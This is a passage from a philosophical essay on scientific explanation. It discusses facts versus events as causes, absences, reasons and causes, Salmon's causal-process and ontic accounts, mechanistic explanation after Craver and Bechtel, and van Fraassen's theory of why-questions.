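In *Causal Slingshots*, Baumgartner argues that those who think facts are causes face a corresponding dilemma, that either every fact causes every other or the reference rule or the equivalence rule fails. Yet both rules seem right for causes. For example, if the fact that Brutus stabbed Caesar caused Caesar's death, then so did the fact that the son of Servilia Caepionis stabbed him, since Brutus was her son. Those who hold that facts are causes disagree about which rule to give up. According to Baumgartner, Hugh Mellor rejects the reference rule and Robert Koons rejects the equivalence rule.

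Robert Cummins and Dale Gottlieb instead objected to Davidson's use of classes. If "F = V" is shorthand for a statement about every x, then "F" does not refer to anything and the reference rule does not apply. If "F" does refer to a class, then "F = V" implies that there is a class of everything. "There was a fire" does not imply this, so the two sentences are not equivalent. Baumgartner agrees that Davidson's version fails because of its formal machinery. He thinks that an older version by the logician Kurt Gödel succeeds, but establishes only half of what Davidson wanted. It supports treating "causes" as a two-place predicate, but leaves open whether the predicate relates events or facts. A realist about explanation can likewise treat "explains" as a relation between two facts that we refer to by name. Needham, in *Causation*, instead keeps a connective between sentences, but gives it a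 modal meaning (one involving necessity and possibility) that blocks the unwanted inferences.

### Finer facts or better descriptions

The realist's natural reply to the substitution test is that a single event has many properties, and there is a separate fact for each. It is one fact that a hurricane struck the coast, and another that the *Times* reported the event on page 5. The first fact explains the catastrophe and the second does not, even if nobody ever reads a newspaper. On this view, explanation is sensitive to descriptions only because different descriptions state different facts.

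It is hard to distinguish facts finely enough without distinguishing them as finely as sentences. If every change of wording yields a new fact, facts look like products of language. Baumgartner reports a useful distinction by Kit Fine: some philosophers identify facts with true propositions, and others with complexes built from things and their properties. A realist needs the second view. On that view, replacing "Brutus" with "Caesar's best-known assassin" in a sentence changes the fact stated only if the longer phrase contributes a further property. Whether that property matters to what we want to explain is a separate question.

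On an epistemic account, the difference lies in what a description conveys to a reader. Someone who remembers page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* can learn what caused the catastrophe from the sentence about that page, while someone who doesn't remember it learns almost nothing. In Strawson's version of this idea, when one fact explains another, coming to know the first tends, in light of other knowledge, to produce an understanding of why the second holds. But he added that a fact's power to explain must have "some basis in the natural world", because otherwise, he thought, causation itself would not exist outside our minds.

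The newspaper example favours the realist on this point. Asked to explain the catastrophe, the well-informed reader would mention the hurricane, and the page number would only have told her which event to think about. The realist must still say why the wind is the right kind of fact to explain the damage and the page number is not. The obvious answer is that the damage depended on the wind but not on the newspaper, and the philosopher Jaegwon Kim later built a realist account on this kind of dependence.

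### Absences

Flora regularly waters her neighbour's orchids. She stops, and they die. We explain their death by her failure to water them, but a failure to do something does not seem to be an event. Beebee (2004), in *Causing and Nothingness*, argues that absences explain without causing anything.

Beebee argues against treating absences as causes. Flora's orchids would have lived if she had watered them, but they would also have lived if you had, or if a cow had got into the house and spilled water on them. If this makes Flora's failure a cause, the cow's absence is a cause too. People distinguish these cases by appealing to norms. Flora broke a habit, a man who ignores his dog's eye infection neglects a moral duty, and a park ranger who fails to inspect a rotten tree neglects a legal one. Beebee thinks that what causes what cannot depend on our norms. She also considers counting only the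 absence of things that could easily have happened, but finds no way to say how easily without being arbitrary. On this proposal, if the dog's owner were negligent enough, his neglect might no longer count as a cause of its blindness, because he would have been unlikely to call a vet.

Beebee nonetheless holds that the orchids died *because* Flora did not water them. She adopts the philosopher David Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. We can do this without naming a cause. We learn from "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" that the history of his death contained a shot, but not which shot it was. Similarly, we learn from the sentence about Flora that the history of the orchids' death contained no watering by her. We also learn that if she had watered them, the roots would have taken up water and the cells would have survived.

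By this standard the orchids also died because *you* did not water them. Beebee accepts this, but she distinguishes a true explanation from an adequate one, and says that in most conversations the sentence about you would be true but inadequate. On her view it is likewise true that she attended a seminar because no hungry polar bear attacked her. This is a realist position, like the one in the road death case, because it holds that the world determines what explains an event, while context determines which explanations are worth giving. It fits ordinary talk badly, because most people would call the sentence about you false. Beebee replies that they mistake a lack of salience for falsity, whereas someone who thinks that explanation is context-relative can say that they are right.

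Absences separate explanation from causation only if causes have to be events. Mellor thinks causes are facts, and counts the fact that Flora did not water the orchids as a cause of their death. He asks how one fact could causally explain another without causing it. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* (2024) rejects several arguments for views like Beebee's, including the argument that they require fewer things to exist. In *The Absent Relata Problem*, Botterill and Lavelle (2013) reverse the usual order by basing our understanding of causation on contrastive causal explanation, which explains why one thing happened rather than another. Redescription therefore gives a stronger reason than absences do to distinguish explanation from causation.

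Some explanations do not seem to involve causes. *On the nature of reasons* (2024) gives the example of the sentence "It is raining or snowing". We can say that it is true because it is raining, but it sounds wrong to say that the rain *causes* it to be true. Many philosophers say that the rain *grounds* its truth, meaning that the sentence is true in virtue of the rain. A realist can accept this by adding grounding alongside causation as a relation that supports explanations. An epistemic account needs no new relation, since anyone who knows that it is raining can see why the sentence is true. But it again faces the problem of direction. If we know that it is raining or snowing, and that it is not snowing, we can infer that it is raining. Those two facts give us an excellent reason to believe that it is raining, but they do not explain why it is.

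### Reasons for believing and reasons for acting

Hempel used the example of a heart attack to distinguish asking why something is the case from asking why anyone should believe it. People use the word "reason" in answering both questions. Mayes, in *Resisting Explanation*, illustrates the difference with a skunk. A sudden stench is a reason to believe that a skunk is near, and a skunk is a reason to expect a stench, but only the skunk explains the stench.

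Mayes reports that Hempel defended his account by saying it is logically possible for a stench to explain a skunk. If we reject such an explanation, he argued, we do so because of our physical theories, and philosophers should not decide the matter in advance. This is partly right, since we did learn from experience where the smell comes from. But a realist can agree and add that we learned which one produces the other.

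The same words can be used to explain something or to give evidence for it. In *Argument-Explanation Complementarity and the Structure of Informal Reasoning*, Mayes gives the example of someone who says, "The dog's leg is broken. It was hit by a car." The speaker may be explaining the injury or offering it as evidence that there was an accident, and Mayes concludes that only the context shows which the speaker intends. The speaker's act therefore depends on context, but this does not make explanation relative to context, because the accident explains the injury in both cases and the injury never explains the accident.

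Confusing explanations with reasons can lead people to accept a claim without evidence. Mayes describes a writer who says that minimum wage laws hurt the poor because employers respond by dismissing some workers and making the rest work harder. This plausibly explains how the harm would occur, and it may persuade readers that the harm is real. But the writer has given no evidence of harm, such as figures showing that low-paid jobs disappear when the minimum wage rises.

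Explanations of action are as sensitive to redescription as the explanation of the catastrophe. Davidson's 1963 paper analysed a person's primary reason for *acting* as a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, paired with a belief that this action is of that kind. A man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping it will do so. Without knowing it, he also alerts a prowler. On Davidson's view, the flipping and the alerting are one action under two descriptions, yet the man's wish for light explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

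A person can have such a pair of attitudes, and act as they recommend, without acting because of them. Suppose someone who poisons Charles wants to spare him pain and also wants him out of the way. Both are reasons the poisoner *has*, and both favour the poisoning, but perhaps only the second is the reason why he did it. Davidson argued that we need the notion of a cause to turn "He had this reason and he acted" into "He acted because he had this reason". He found no other account of that "because" in the work of philosophers who denied that reasons are causes. He did not think he had given a complete definition, because he allowed that a reason might fit an action and cause it without being the reason for which the person acted.

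Davidson's view also shows that these explanations are factive only in that the agent must have held the belief; the belief itself can be false. If I step on your toes because I think you stepped on mine, my belief explains what I did even if I am mistaken.

One can accept that reasons cause actions and still deny that we explain actions causally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanatory Epiphenomenalism*, Neil Campbell holds that a reason explains an action by showing that it was rational, and that this differs from fitting the action into a causal generalisation. Steven Yalowitz, who wrote the entry, objects that the conclusion does not follow, because an explanation may both show that an action was rational and identify its cause. The poisoner's case supports Yalowitz, because both motives make the poisoning equally intelligible and only the question of which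 one caused it distinguishes them.

### Spohn and Skow

Davidson used causes to pick out the reasons that explain. Since the 1980s, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has done the reverse, defining causes as a special kind of conditional reason. A is a *reason* for B, relative to someone's epistemic state, if supposing A makes B more credible to that person than supposing that A is false. A is a direct *cause* of B, relative to the same state, if both occur, A comes first, and A is still a reason for B given the other circumstances before B.

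Suppose you think a storm is 80 per cent likely if the air pressure has dropped and 10 per cent likely if it has not. A falling barometer is a reason to expect a storm, since it suggests that the pressure has dropped. But once you take the drop as given, the storm is 80 per cent likely whether or not the barometer fell, so the barometer's fall is not a cause of the storm. Similarly, John Jones's birth-control pills are not a cause of his not becoming pregnant, because once we take it as given that he is a man, they make no difference to whether we expect him to become pregnant. The order of time rules out explaining earlier events by later ones. For deterministic cases, Spohn replaced probabilities with *ranking functions*, which measure in whole numbers how firmly someone disbelieves a proposition.

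Spohn's proposal distinguishes evidence from causes without assuming the notion of a cause. But it makes whether A causes B depend on an epistemic state, so A may cause B relative to one person's beliefs and not another's. Spohn recognised this and tried to remove the relativity by identifying features of the world that would make some epistemic states objectively correct. If that fails, his account threatens Davidson and Strawson's shared view that causation, at least, is the same however we think about it.

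Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, defends the view from his 2016 book *Reasons Why* that every reason why an event occurred is either a cause or a ground of it. For instance, a room may have become warmer because the average kinetic energy of its molecules rose, which constitutes the warming rather than causing it. On this view, a stench can be evidence that a skunk is present without being a reason why the skunk is there, because the stench neither causes nor grounds its presence. Pincock (2017), in a review of *Reasons Why*, notes that Skow treats explaining as something people do with words and thinks philosophers of science need an account of reasons why instead.

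Laws are harder for Skow to account for, since they seem to explain events without causing them. Suppose someone drops a rock from a height of one metre and it lands at 4.4 metres per second. The speed s follows from the law s = √(2gd), where d is the height and g is the acceleration of free fall. Skow says that the drop is the reason why the rock landed at that speed, and that the law is a reason *why the drop is a reason*, which he calls a second-level reason.

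Second-level reasons need not be reasons why the event occurred. Jill throws a rock at a window, Joan catches the rock, and the window stays intact. Joan's catch is a reason why the window is intact, and it is a reason because Jill threw the rock. But Jill's throw is not a reason why the window is intact. Skow suggests that we are inclined to include laws among the reasons for an event because a good response to a question often contains more than the answer. If someone asks whether Caleb is coming to a party, "No, he's sick" also answers the likely follow-up question of why he isn't coming. On this view, Hempel mistakenly treated the answer to a follow-up question as part of the explanation.

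Skow treats apparent cases of non-causal explanation in the same way. R. A. Fisher explained why there are about as many men as women by showing that whenever one sex is scarcer, parents who have more children of that sex tend to have more grandchildren. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that this explanation is not causal, because it shows that the ratio would have become equal from almost any starting point. Skow replies that the cause is the rather unspecific fact that the population never consisted entirely of one sex, and that Fisher's reasoning shows why this fact is a reason. Marc Lange's example is a mother who cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children. Skow can again count the number of strawberries as a cause and place the arithmetic at the second level.

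Skow's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that laws need not be reasons why events occur to the claim that they never are. He admits that he has no direct argument for the stronger claim. His own example shows that something can be a reason at both levels, because the oxygen in the room is a reason why the match lit and also a reason why striking it was effective. Pincock adds that James Woodward, who analyses causes through what would happen if we intervened, holds that causation consists partly in a general regularity. If so, a regularity belongs in the reason why the event occurred, and Woodward has not confused two levels.

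A realist who begins with causation can readily explain why the stench is only evidence, since causation has a direction that evidence lacks. Distinguishing explanations from causes is harder. The realist needs facts finer than events, grounding or something like it for the warm room, a decision about absences, and a way to exclude causal influences that do not explain. An epistemic account can separate explanations from causes more easily, because what people come to understand depends on how they describe things. It must instead say what turns a reason for believing something into a reason why it is so. Several formal accounts require the explanans to be a cause, and so take the direction of explanation from the world. Spohn's account does not do this, but it has to make both causes and explanations relative to belief, at least at first.

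## Explanation as something in the world, from Salmon to Craver

If explanations take their direction from the world, perhaps they are things in the world. Hempel came close to this view, apparently without meaning to. Near the beginning of his 1965 essay, he calls an explanation an argument to the effect that the explanandum was to be expected. At the end, he writes that science explains phenomena by showing that they "fit into a nomic nexus", or network of laws. Only the first description requires someone who could have an expectation. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, pointed out that the two descriptions do not agree, and suspected that Hempel had not noticed.

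Building on work by Coffa and Mellor, Salmon distinguished three conceptions of explanation:

- On the *epistemic* conception, in Hempel's version, an explanation shows that an event was to be expected.
- On the *modal* conception, it shows that the event had to happen, given the circumstances.
- On the *ontic* conception, it shows how the event fits into the causes, laws and mechanisms of the world.

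Coffa held an especially strong form of the ontic conception. For him, the explanation of an event is whatever produced it, and the sentences we call explanations only report it. In 1976 some people who attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia fell ill, and nobody could explain the outbreak until researchers identified the *Legionella* bacterium. On Coffa's view, the explanation existed before the researchers found it.

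If every event has a cause that determines it, it hardly matters which conception of explanation we choose. An astronomer who knows the laws of motion and a comet's earlier path can deduce when it will return. The deduction shows that the return was to be expected, that it had to happen, and how it fits the laws.

The three conceptions differ on events that happen by irreducible chance. A uranium-238 nucleus lasts 6.5 billion years on average, so the probability that a given one will decay in the next year is about one in 6.5 billion. Suppose one does. On the modal conception, nothing explains the decay, because it did not have to happen. On Hempel's version of the epistemic conception, nothing explains it either, because it was not to be expected. Yet physicists know the law that gives this probability, and they can derive that law from quantum theory, on which an alpha particle has a small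 chance of "tunnelling" out of the nucleus. On the ontic conception, this explains the decay, and the low probability does not make the explanation any worse.

The example comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. As Salmon reports, Railton argued that Hempel's demand for lawful expectability combines two requirements, lawfulness and expectability, that can conflict. The decay is lawful but was not to be expected, and Railton thought lawfulness is what matters.

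Mellor tried to adapt the modal conception to chance by allowing degrees of necessity. If the circumstances make an event probable, they partly entail it, and the more strongly they entail it, the better they explain it. Salmon objected that to measure partial entailment one must first assign a probability to every statement in the language. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and nothing in the world favours one of them. Even if somebody solved that problem, the explanation in the uranium case would be almost worthless.

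The argument from chance is strong against Hempel but does not refute epistemic accounts in general. Salmon himself listed two other versions. The psychologist James Greeno measured how much information a theory transmits, which doesn't require that the explanandum be probable. Bromberger and van Fraassen treated explanations as answers to questions. Chance also raises a problem for the ontic conception. The same law and tunnelling mechanism apply both to a nucleus that decays and to a neighbouring one that does not, so they cannot explain the difference. A defender of the ontic conception has to say that nothing explains it, because nothing in the world could.

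Railton (1989), in *Explanation and Metaphysical Controversy*, suggested why Hempel's requirements might seem natural. If we expect science eventually to find hidden factors that determine every event, a statistical explanation is a step towards a deductive one. It then makes sense to judge it relative to current knowledge, and to rate it more highly as the probability approaches 1. But if some processes are irreducibly chancy, there is little reason for either requirement. Railton did not claim to have shown that Hempel reasoned this way. He concluded more generally that our judgements about examples are not neutral data for testing theories of explanation, because they depend on our general picture of the world.

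### From statistics to causal processes

Around 1970 Salmon proposed an alternative to Hempel's account, the *statistical-relevance model*, which requires an explanation to cite something that changes the probability of an event, even if the event remains improbable. For example, in 1957 soldiers watched an atomic test, code-named Smokey, at close range, and eight of the 2,235 reportedly developed leukaemia. The disease was therefore unlikely for any one soldier, at less than 0.4 per cent, but more likely than normal.

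The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* sets out the model. Let A be a class, such as soldiers, and B an attribute, such as leukaemia. A property C is *statistically relevant* to B within A if p(B | A & C) ≠ p(B | A), meaning that B is more or less common among the As that are C than among As in general. To explain why a particular A is B, we divide A by every relevant property until no further division would change the probabilities, and we leave out all irrelevant properties. The explanation consists of the resulting classes, the probability of B in each, and the class to which the individual belongs. John Jones's birth-control pills are therefore not part of the explanation of why he isn't pregnant, because men who take them become pregnant exactly as often as men who don't. Salmon meant the probabilities to be facts about the world, though he admitted that investigators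 often do not know whether they have found every relevant property.

By 1978 Salmon no longer thought that a list of relevant factors was enough. In *Why Ask, "Why?"?* (Salmon 1978), he wrote that such a list was not "much of anything in the way of an explanation". Sailors knew long before Newton that the tides go with the position and phase of the moon, but they rightly believed that they did not understand why the tides rise and fall. Such a correlation itself needs a causal explanation. For the soldiers, the explanation is that the bomb emitted radiation, which travelled outwards and altered cells in their bodies, making them susceptible to leukaemia. Each step in this process may be causal even if it is a matter of chance.

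Salmon therefore had to say what a causal connection is without relying on statistics alone. He started from *processes*, which are things that continue through space and time, such as a moving car, a beam of light or a shadow. Some carry causal influence, and he called the rest *pseudo-processes*.

If a lamp turns once a second at the centre of a circular wall with a radius of 50,000 kilometres, its spot of light moves along the wall at about 314,000 kilometres a second, faster than light. This doesn't violate relativity, because nothing travels from one part of the wall to the next. In *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, Hitchcock (1995) describes a filter held in front of one small section of the wall. The spot would dim as it crossed that section and then recover, so nobody could use it to send a message along the wall. By contrast, a beam that passes through red glass on its way from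 the lamp stays red until it reaches the wall.

Salmon turned this contrast into a definition. A process *transmits a mark* from point A to point B if a single interaction at A changes a characteristic that would otherwise have stayed the same between A and B, and the change is present at B and at every stage between them without further intervention. A process is causal if it can transmit a mark. A car scraped by a stone wall keeps the scrape as it drives on, while its shadow bends as it crosses the wall and then regains its shape.

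Hume looked for a connection between cause and effect and did not find one. Salmon argued that the connection is a continuous causal process. He did not think this introduces a mysterious power, because transmitting a mark requires only that the mark be at the right places at the right times. He borrowed the idea from Bertrand Russell's solution to Zeno's paradox of the arrow, in which the arrow moves simply by being at each point of its path at the corresponding moment.

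Processes carry influence, but changes begin in *interactions*. When two billiard balls collide, the motion of each changes and stays changed, so the collision is an interaction. Two light beams that cross continue unchanged, so their crossing is not. In 1978 Salmon described the difference using the probabilities of joint effects. Suppose a mother carries a gene for colour-blindness. Each of her two sons has a probability of ½ of being colour-blind, and the probability that both are is ½ × ½ = ¼. Once we know that she carries the gene, learning one son's condition doesn't help us predict the other's. In Salmon's contrasting case, a photon strikes an electron. Suppose the photon has a probability of 0.1 of leaving with a certain energy, and the electron has the same probability of leaving with the remaining energy. The probability of both is 0.1, rather than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because energy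 is conserved and neither result can occur without the other. Salmon took this closer correlation as the sign of an interaction.

### The demon that predicts everything

In 1978, Salmon asked his audience to imagine having the knowledge of Laplace's demon. This intelligence, described by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, knows every law of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment. If determinism is true, it can work out the entire past and future. Salmon asked whether its scientific knowledge would be complete.

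If explaining something is inferring it from laws and particular facts, Laplace's demon can explain everything. But the demon can infer earlier events from later ones as well as later events from earlier ones. From the positions of the sun, earth and moon next week, it can calculate that there was an eclipse last week, though nobody would say that those positions explain the eclipse. Similarly, a newspaper report of a crash lets us infer details that nobody could have predicted an hour beforehand, but the report did not cause the crash. Salmon concluded that we infer most easily from later events to earlier ones, while explanations run from earlier to later. He therefore doubted that explanations are arguments.

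Salmon answered that the demon might fail to distinguish causal laws from other regularities, or might not know which processes carry influence and where interactions produce changes. It would then not know the mechanisms that produce events, and Salmon thought this knowledge is what we want when we ask why.

Whether the demon lacks this knowledge depends on how much we put into the original description. If it knows every fact, it already knows which processes are causal, so the thought experiment doesn't show that an explanation goes beyond a complete description of the world. Like the flagpole case, it shows only that being able to infer something is different from being able to explain it. Salmon later drew a related distinction between a description that records only appearances, which leaves out hidden mechanisms, and a description in a wider sense, which includes the molecules in the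 air and their collisions.

Van Fraassen's argument about an omniscient being suggests instead that the demon knows all the facts about causes and lacks only human interests. Salmon came to accept part of this. He called his own question "inept" because people ask why when something puzzles them, and nothing would puzzle the demon. He thought van Fraassen would probably agree.

The concession is smaller than it looks, because to tell us why there was a storm, the demon must know that the drop in pressure produced it and the falling barometer did not, even if it has never wondered about either. Salmon therefore dropped the demon but kept the question of what makes some information explanatory. Van Fraassen's point explains why the demon doesn't ask why the storm happened, but not why citing the barometer would be the wrong answer.

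Salmon later allowed that there is more than one kind of understanding. Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher had argued that science explains by *unification*, accounting for many phenomena with few assumptions. In *Scientific Explanation*, Salmon (1990) describes a boy holding a helium balloon on an aeroplane. When the plane accelerates for take-off, the balloon moves forwards, which surprises the passengers. One explanation is that the rear wall pushes on the air and raises the pressure at the back, and the balloon moves towards the thinner air because it is lighter than the air it displaces. Another uses Einstein's principle that acceleration is equivalent to a gravitational field. The balloon moves forwards in the accelerating plane for the same reason that it rises against gravity. Salmon considered both explanations legitimate, but he would have given the boy the pressure explanation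 because the other is too advanced for him.

Here, as in the road death, context only selects among explanations. Salmon also adopted Railton's idea of an ideal text containing everything relevant to an event, from which investigators pick the parts that interest them. Unification fits less easily into an ontic conception, because the number of assumptions we need seems to be a fact about our theories. Salmon had already suggested an answer in 1978. Deducing Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's mechanics shows that one physical regularity is part of a larger one, and he held that this relation between the regularities is what explains.

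### Chalk on the cue ball

Critics found cases that Salmon's definitions misclassified. In one case from Kitcher, which Hitchcock quotes, a vehicle on skis slides across an ice rink and casts a shadow. Somebody throws an object that lands on the edge of the shadow and slides at the same speed. The shadow changes shape and stays that way, so it seems to transmit a mark. Critics blamed such cases on the "would have" in the definition, which Salmon regretted having to use.

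In 1994 Salmon therefore adapted a proposal by the philosopher Phil Dowe. On the new definition, a causal process transmits a *conserved quantity*, such as momentum or electric charge, and an interaction exchanges one. Salmon leaned towards a variant that uses quantities on which all observers agree, however they are moving. Hitchcock objected that a shadow could still count as a causal process. If it moves across an evenly charged metal plate and always covers the same area, it always contains the same amount of charge. He also suspected that the definition was circular, because a conserved quantity is one that stays constant in a closed system, and a closed system is one that has no causal interactions with anything else. Hitchcock did not conclude that the distinction between beams and spots is unreal, since physics relies on it, but he thought that Salmon's definitions were useful guides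 to it and not reductions of it to something simpler.

His main objection would hold even if the definitions were perfect. A pool player chalks her cue and hits the cue ball, which knocks the eight ball into the corner pocket. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and also leaves a spot of blue chalk on it. The ball carries both along its path, so both are marks that it transmits. Only the momentum matters to where the eight ball ends up. Yet the network of processes and interactions that led to the result consists of a cue, a moving ball, a collision and another moving ball, and nothing in it shows that the momentum is relevant and the chalk is not.

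Conserved quantities exclude the blue spot but do not solve the problem, because the ball also carries electric charge, which is conserved and has nothing to do with the shot. The same objection applies to the cases that Salmon had used against Hempel. John Jones's body interacts with the pills he swallows, and the salt interacts with a wand if the person casting the spell touches it with one.

Hitchcock observed that our judgements of relevance match our judgements about what would have happened otherwise. For example, we judge the chalk irrelevant, and the eight ball would still have gone in without it. Salmon could also have returned to statistics to account for relevance, since he still held in 1984 that explanations have a statistical basis. But Hitchcock found that basis unclear, because Salmon treats correlations in some passages as something that causes must explain and in others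 only as evidence of causes. Hitchcock tentatively suggested that relevance might consist of physical connections and probabilities together.

The objection limits what a realist can say, but it does not support making explanation relative to context, because the chalk is irrelevant to the shot no matter who asks about it. As with the hurricane, the explanation must be a fact, not an object or an event. In this case it is the fact that the ball had a certain momentum. To know that this fact is relevant, we need to compare the shot with other actual or possible shots. Salmon had hoped to find explanations in the network of processes itself, relying as little as possible on claims about what would have happened otherwise, but Hitchcock's example suggests that he could not.

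### Are mechanisms explanations?

Salmon distinguished the causes that lead up to an event from the inner workings that make it the kind of event it is. Philosophers of biology and neuroscience began studying these inner workings around 2000. They describe a *mechanism* as a set of parts whose organised activities produce some phenomenon. A standard example is the mechanism behind the action potential, the brief electrical pulse a nerve cell uses to send a signal. Channels in the cell's membrane open and let sodium ions in, which reverses the voltage across the membrane. Potassium ions then flow out and restore the original voltage.

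Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, defends the ontic conception in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation* (2014). He begins by separating four senses in which people speak of explaining. Applied to the action potential, they are:

- *Communicative*: A lecturer explains the action potential to her students.
- *Textual*: A set of equations or a diagram explains it.
- *Cognitive*: A student's mental model of the ions and channels explains it.
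- *Ontic*: The flow of sodium and potassium ions explains it.

Craver argues that the ontic sense comes first because a theory of explanation has two tasks that it cannot carry out by studying representations alone. It must distinguish explanation from other scientific achievements, such as prediction and description, and it must say when an explanation succeeds. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that accurately reproduced the course of the action potential, but they warned that this success was no evidence for the mechanism they tentatively had in mind. The equations described how easily ions crossed the membrane at each moment, but not the channels that let them through, which other researchers discovered later. The equations were already precise, general and good at prediction. They fell short as an explanation because they did not describe the parts that produce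 the action potential, not because of their form.

William Bechtel agrees that biologists explain by describing mechanisms but disagrees about what the explanation is. In *Explanation: A Mechanist Alternative* (2005), he and Adele Abrahamsen argue that explaining is something scientists do. Ions cross membranes whether or not anyone explains how, and their crossing is not itself an explanation. Scientists explain by representing the mechanism in words, diagrams or mental simulations and working out how its parts produce the phenomenon. Mistaken explanations support this view. Someone who explains burning by the release of phlogiston has offered an explanation, though a wrong one, and that explanation cannot be a mechanism in the world because phlogiston does not exist.

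Craver can reply that the phlogiston theory is an explanation only in the textual sense, and that it fails because nothing in the world corresponds to it. But Bechtel can similarly reinterpret the sentences Craver favours. When we say that the ions explain the pulse, we may mean only that a good explanation would mention them.

In *Ontic Explanation Is Either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both* (2018), Cory Wright and Dingmar van Eck argue that the case for the ontic conception rests on an invalid inference. Even if a good explanation must describe the mechanism that actually produces the phenomenon, it does not follow that the mechanism is an explanation, just as the streets of Paris are not a map even though a good map of Paris must match them.

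A defender of the ontic conception might retreat to the weaker claim that explanations are representations but must meet *ontic constraints*, such as describing the real parts and what they do. Wright and van Eck reply that this gives up the ontic conception. If the world only constrains explanations, then explanations are not themselves things in the world, and Bechtel never denied that an explanation should describe its mechanism correctly. They are right that the defender has conceded what kind of thing an explanation is. But the weaker claim preserves most of Craver's argument about Hodgkin and Huxley, that we cannot tell whether equations explain by looking only at the equations.

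Phyllis Illari had already recommended thinking in terms of constraints in *Mechanistic Explanation: Integrating the Ontic and Epistemic* (2013). She proposes that a good mechanistic explanation must satisfy ontic norms by describing the actual mechanism, and epistemic norms by describing it in a way that helps people understand it. A diagram showing channels that the cell lacks would therefore fail even if every student found it illuminating, as would a correct description from which nobody could learn anything. She argues that Craver and Bechtel both accept this in practice, and that neither kind of norm is more fundamental than the other.

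Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "explanation." Both sides agree that ions crossed the membranes of nerve cells and produced electrical pulses long before anyone studied them, and that a good account must describe this process correctly. These points hold whether we call the ions or the account "the explanation."

The disagreement about norms is substantive. Suppose that a correct account of some mechanism, free of irrelevant detail, were still far too long for anyone to follow. If intelligibility only helps people communicate an explanation, this account explains the phenomenon but is of no use to us. If intelligibility is part of what makes an account explain, this account does not explain the phenomenon, and a shorter one might explain it to a physiologist but not to a beginner. Explanation would then be relative to context. A philosopher who thinks, like Bechtel, that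 explanations are representations can accept either view, because the claim that scientists make explanations leaves open whether facts about the world alone determine which of them explain.

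## Explanation as an answer to a question, in van Fraassen and Achinstein

Bechtel's claim that scientists make explanations leaves open what they make. Van Fraassen had proposed in a 1977 paper that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, a view he developed in *The Scientific Image*. For example, the statement that a car's brakes were defective is ordinary information, and it is an explanation only in relation to a question it answers.

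### What a why-question asks

The wording of a why-question rarely settles which explanation the asker wants. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he chose the apple over the other fruit in the garden, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he chose the apple over other fruit. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who told a priest that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. The priest presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than something else.

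A question's contrast class is the set of alternatives that the questioner has in mind. Van Fraassen took this idea from unpublished work by Bengt Hansson and added the relevance relation, the kind of reason that the questioner wants. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son answers that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The answer is impudent if the father wants to know who is coming to visit, but it is what he needs if they are rewiring the house and he fears he has caused a short circuit. In both cases, the contrast is between the light being on and its being off.

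A why-question therefore has three parts, which van Fraassen writes as ⟨P, X, R⟩:

- P is the *topic*, the statement that the questioner wants explained.
- X is the contrast class, a set of statements that includes P.
- R is the relevance relation. A statement A bears R to P and X if it gives the kind of reason that the questioner wants.

A *direct answer* has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A bears R to P and X. It is true if P and A are true and every other member of X is false. On this account, "because" indicates only that A is a reason of the kind requested. Van Fraassen imagines that a milkman's clatter woke him and he got up at seven. If someone asks what led up to his getting up, he will say "because the milkman woke me". If they ask for his motive, he will say that he had no real reason, and may mention the milkman without saying "because".

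Van Fraassen's paresis example shows how the quality of an answer depends on the contrast class. Suppose a mayor has paresis, and someone asks what in his medical history led to it. The answer is that he had untreated syphilis. This is a good answer if the contrast class consists of the mayor and his brothers, who never had syphilis, because the disease gave him about a one in four chance of developing paresis, while his brothers had none. If the contrast class is instead the members of his country club, all of whom had untreated syphilis, each of them had the same chance as the mayor, so his syphilis does not explain why he got paresis and they did not.

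This resolves the disagreement between Scriven, who said that syphilis explains paresis, and Hempel, who denied it, because each was right about a different question. A realist can accept this solution, because once we specify the contrast class, the medical facts determine whether syphilis makes the difference. The relevance relation is harder for a realist to accept, at least if people's interests alone determine what can count as a reason.

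### Rejecting a question

Sometimes the right response to a why-question is to reject it. Van Fraassen holds that a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the other members of its contrast class are false, and that at least one true statement bears the relevance relation to the topic and that class. For example, it makes no sense to ask why Peter rather than Paul has paresis if both have it.

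Let K be the theories and factual information that the people in a conversation accept. The question *arises* in that context if K implies that the topic is true and its rivals are false, and K does not imply that every relevant statement is false. A question can therefore arise even if nobody knows the answer or it has no true answer. It can also arise in one period and not in another. Followers of Aristotle asked why a body keeps moving when no force acts on it, but followers of Galileo rejected the question. Newton's contemporaries thought his theory described gravity without explaining it, but physicists later stopped treating this as a defect.

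The definition distinguishes two cases that look alike. Suppose we ask what earlier event made a uranium atom decay now and not an hour later. If we accept that quantum theory is complete, K implies that there was no such event, so the question does not arise. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, says that the question about the mayor and his club does not arise either, because medical science implies that it has no answer. But van Fraassen himself says that medical science is incomplete and that researchers hope to find the answer. By his definition, the question does arise, although nobody can answer it yet.

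### Ranking the answers

A direct answer can still be poor. Van Fraassen evaluates the answer "because A" by asking how probable A is given background knowledge K, how far A *favours* the topic over its rivals, and whether a better answer is available. He is less confident about this part of his theory.

As with Hempel's statistical explanations, we cannot measure favouring against everything in K, because K already includes the topic. We have to use only a part of K, which van Fraassen calls K(Q) and which contains general theories and some particular facts, but nothing that implies the topic. Van Fraassen says neither he nor the other authors he discusses can say much about how to select this part, so he leaves that to context.

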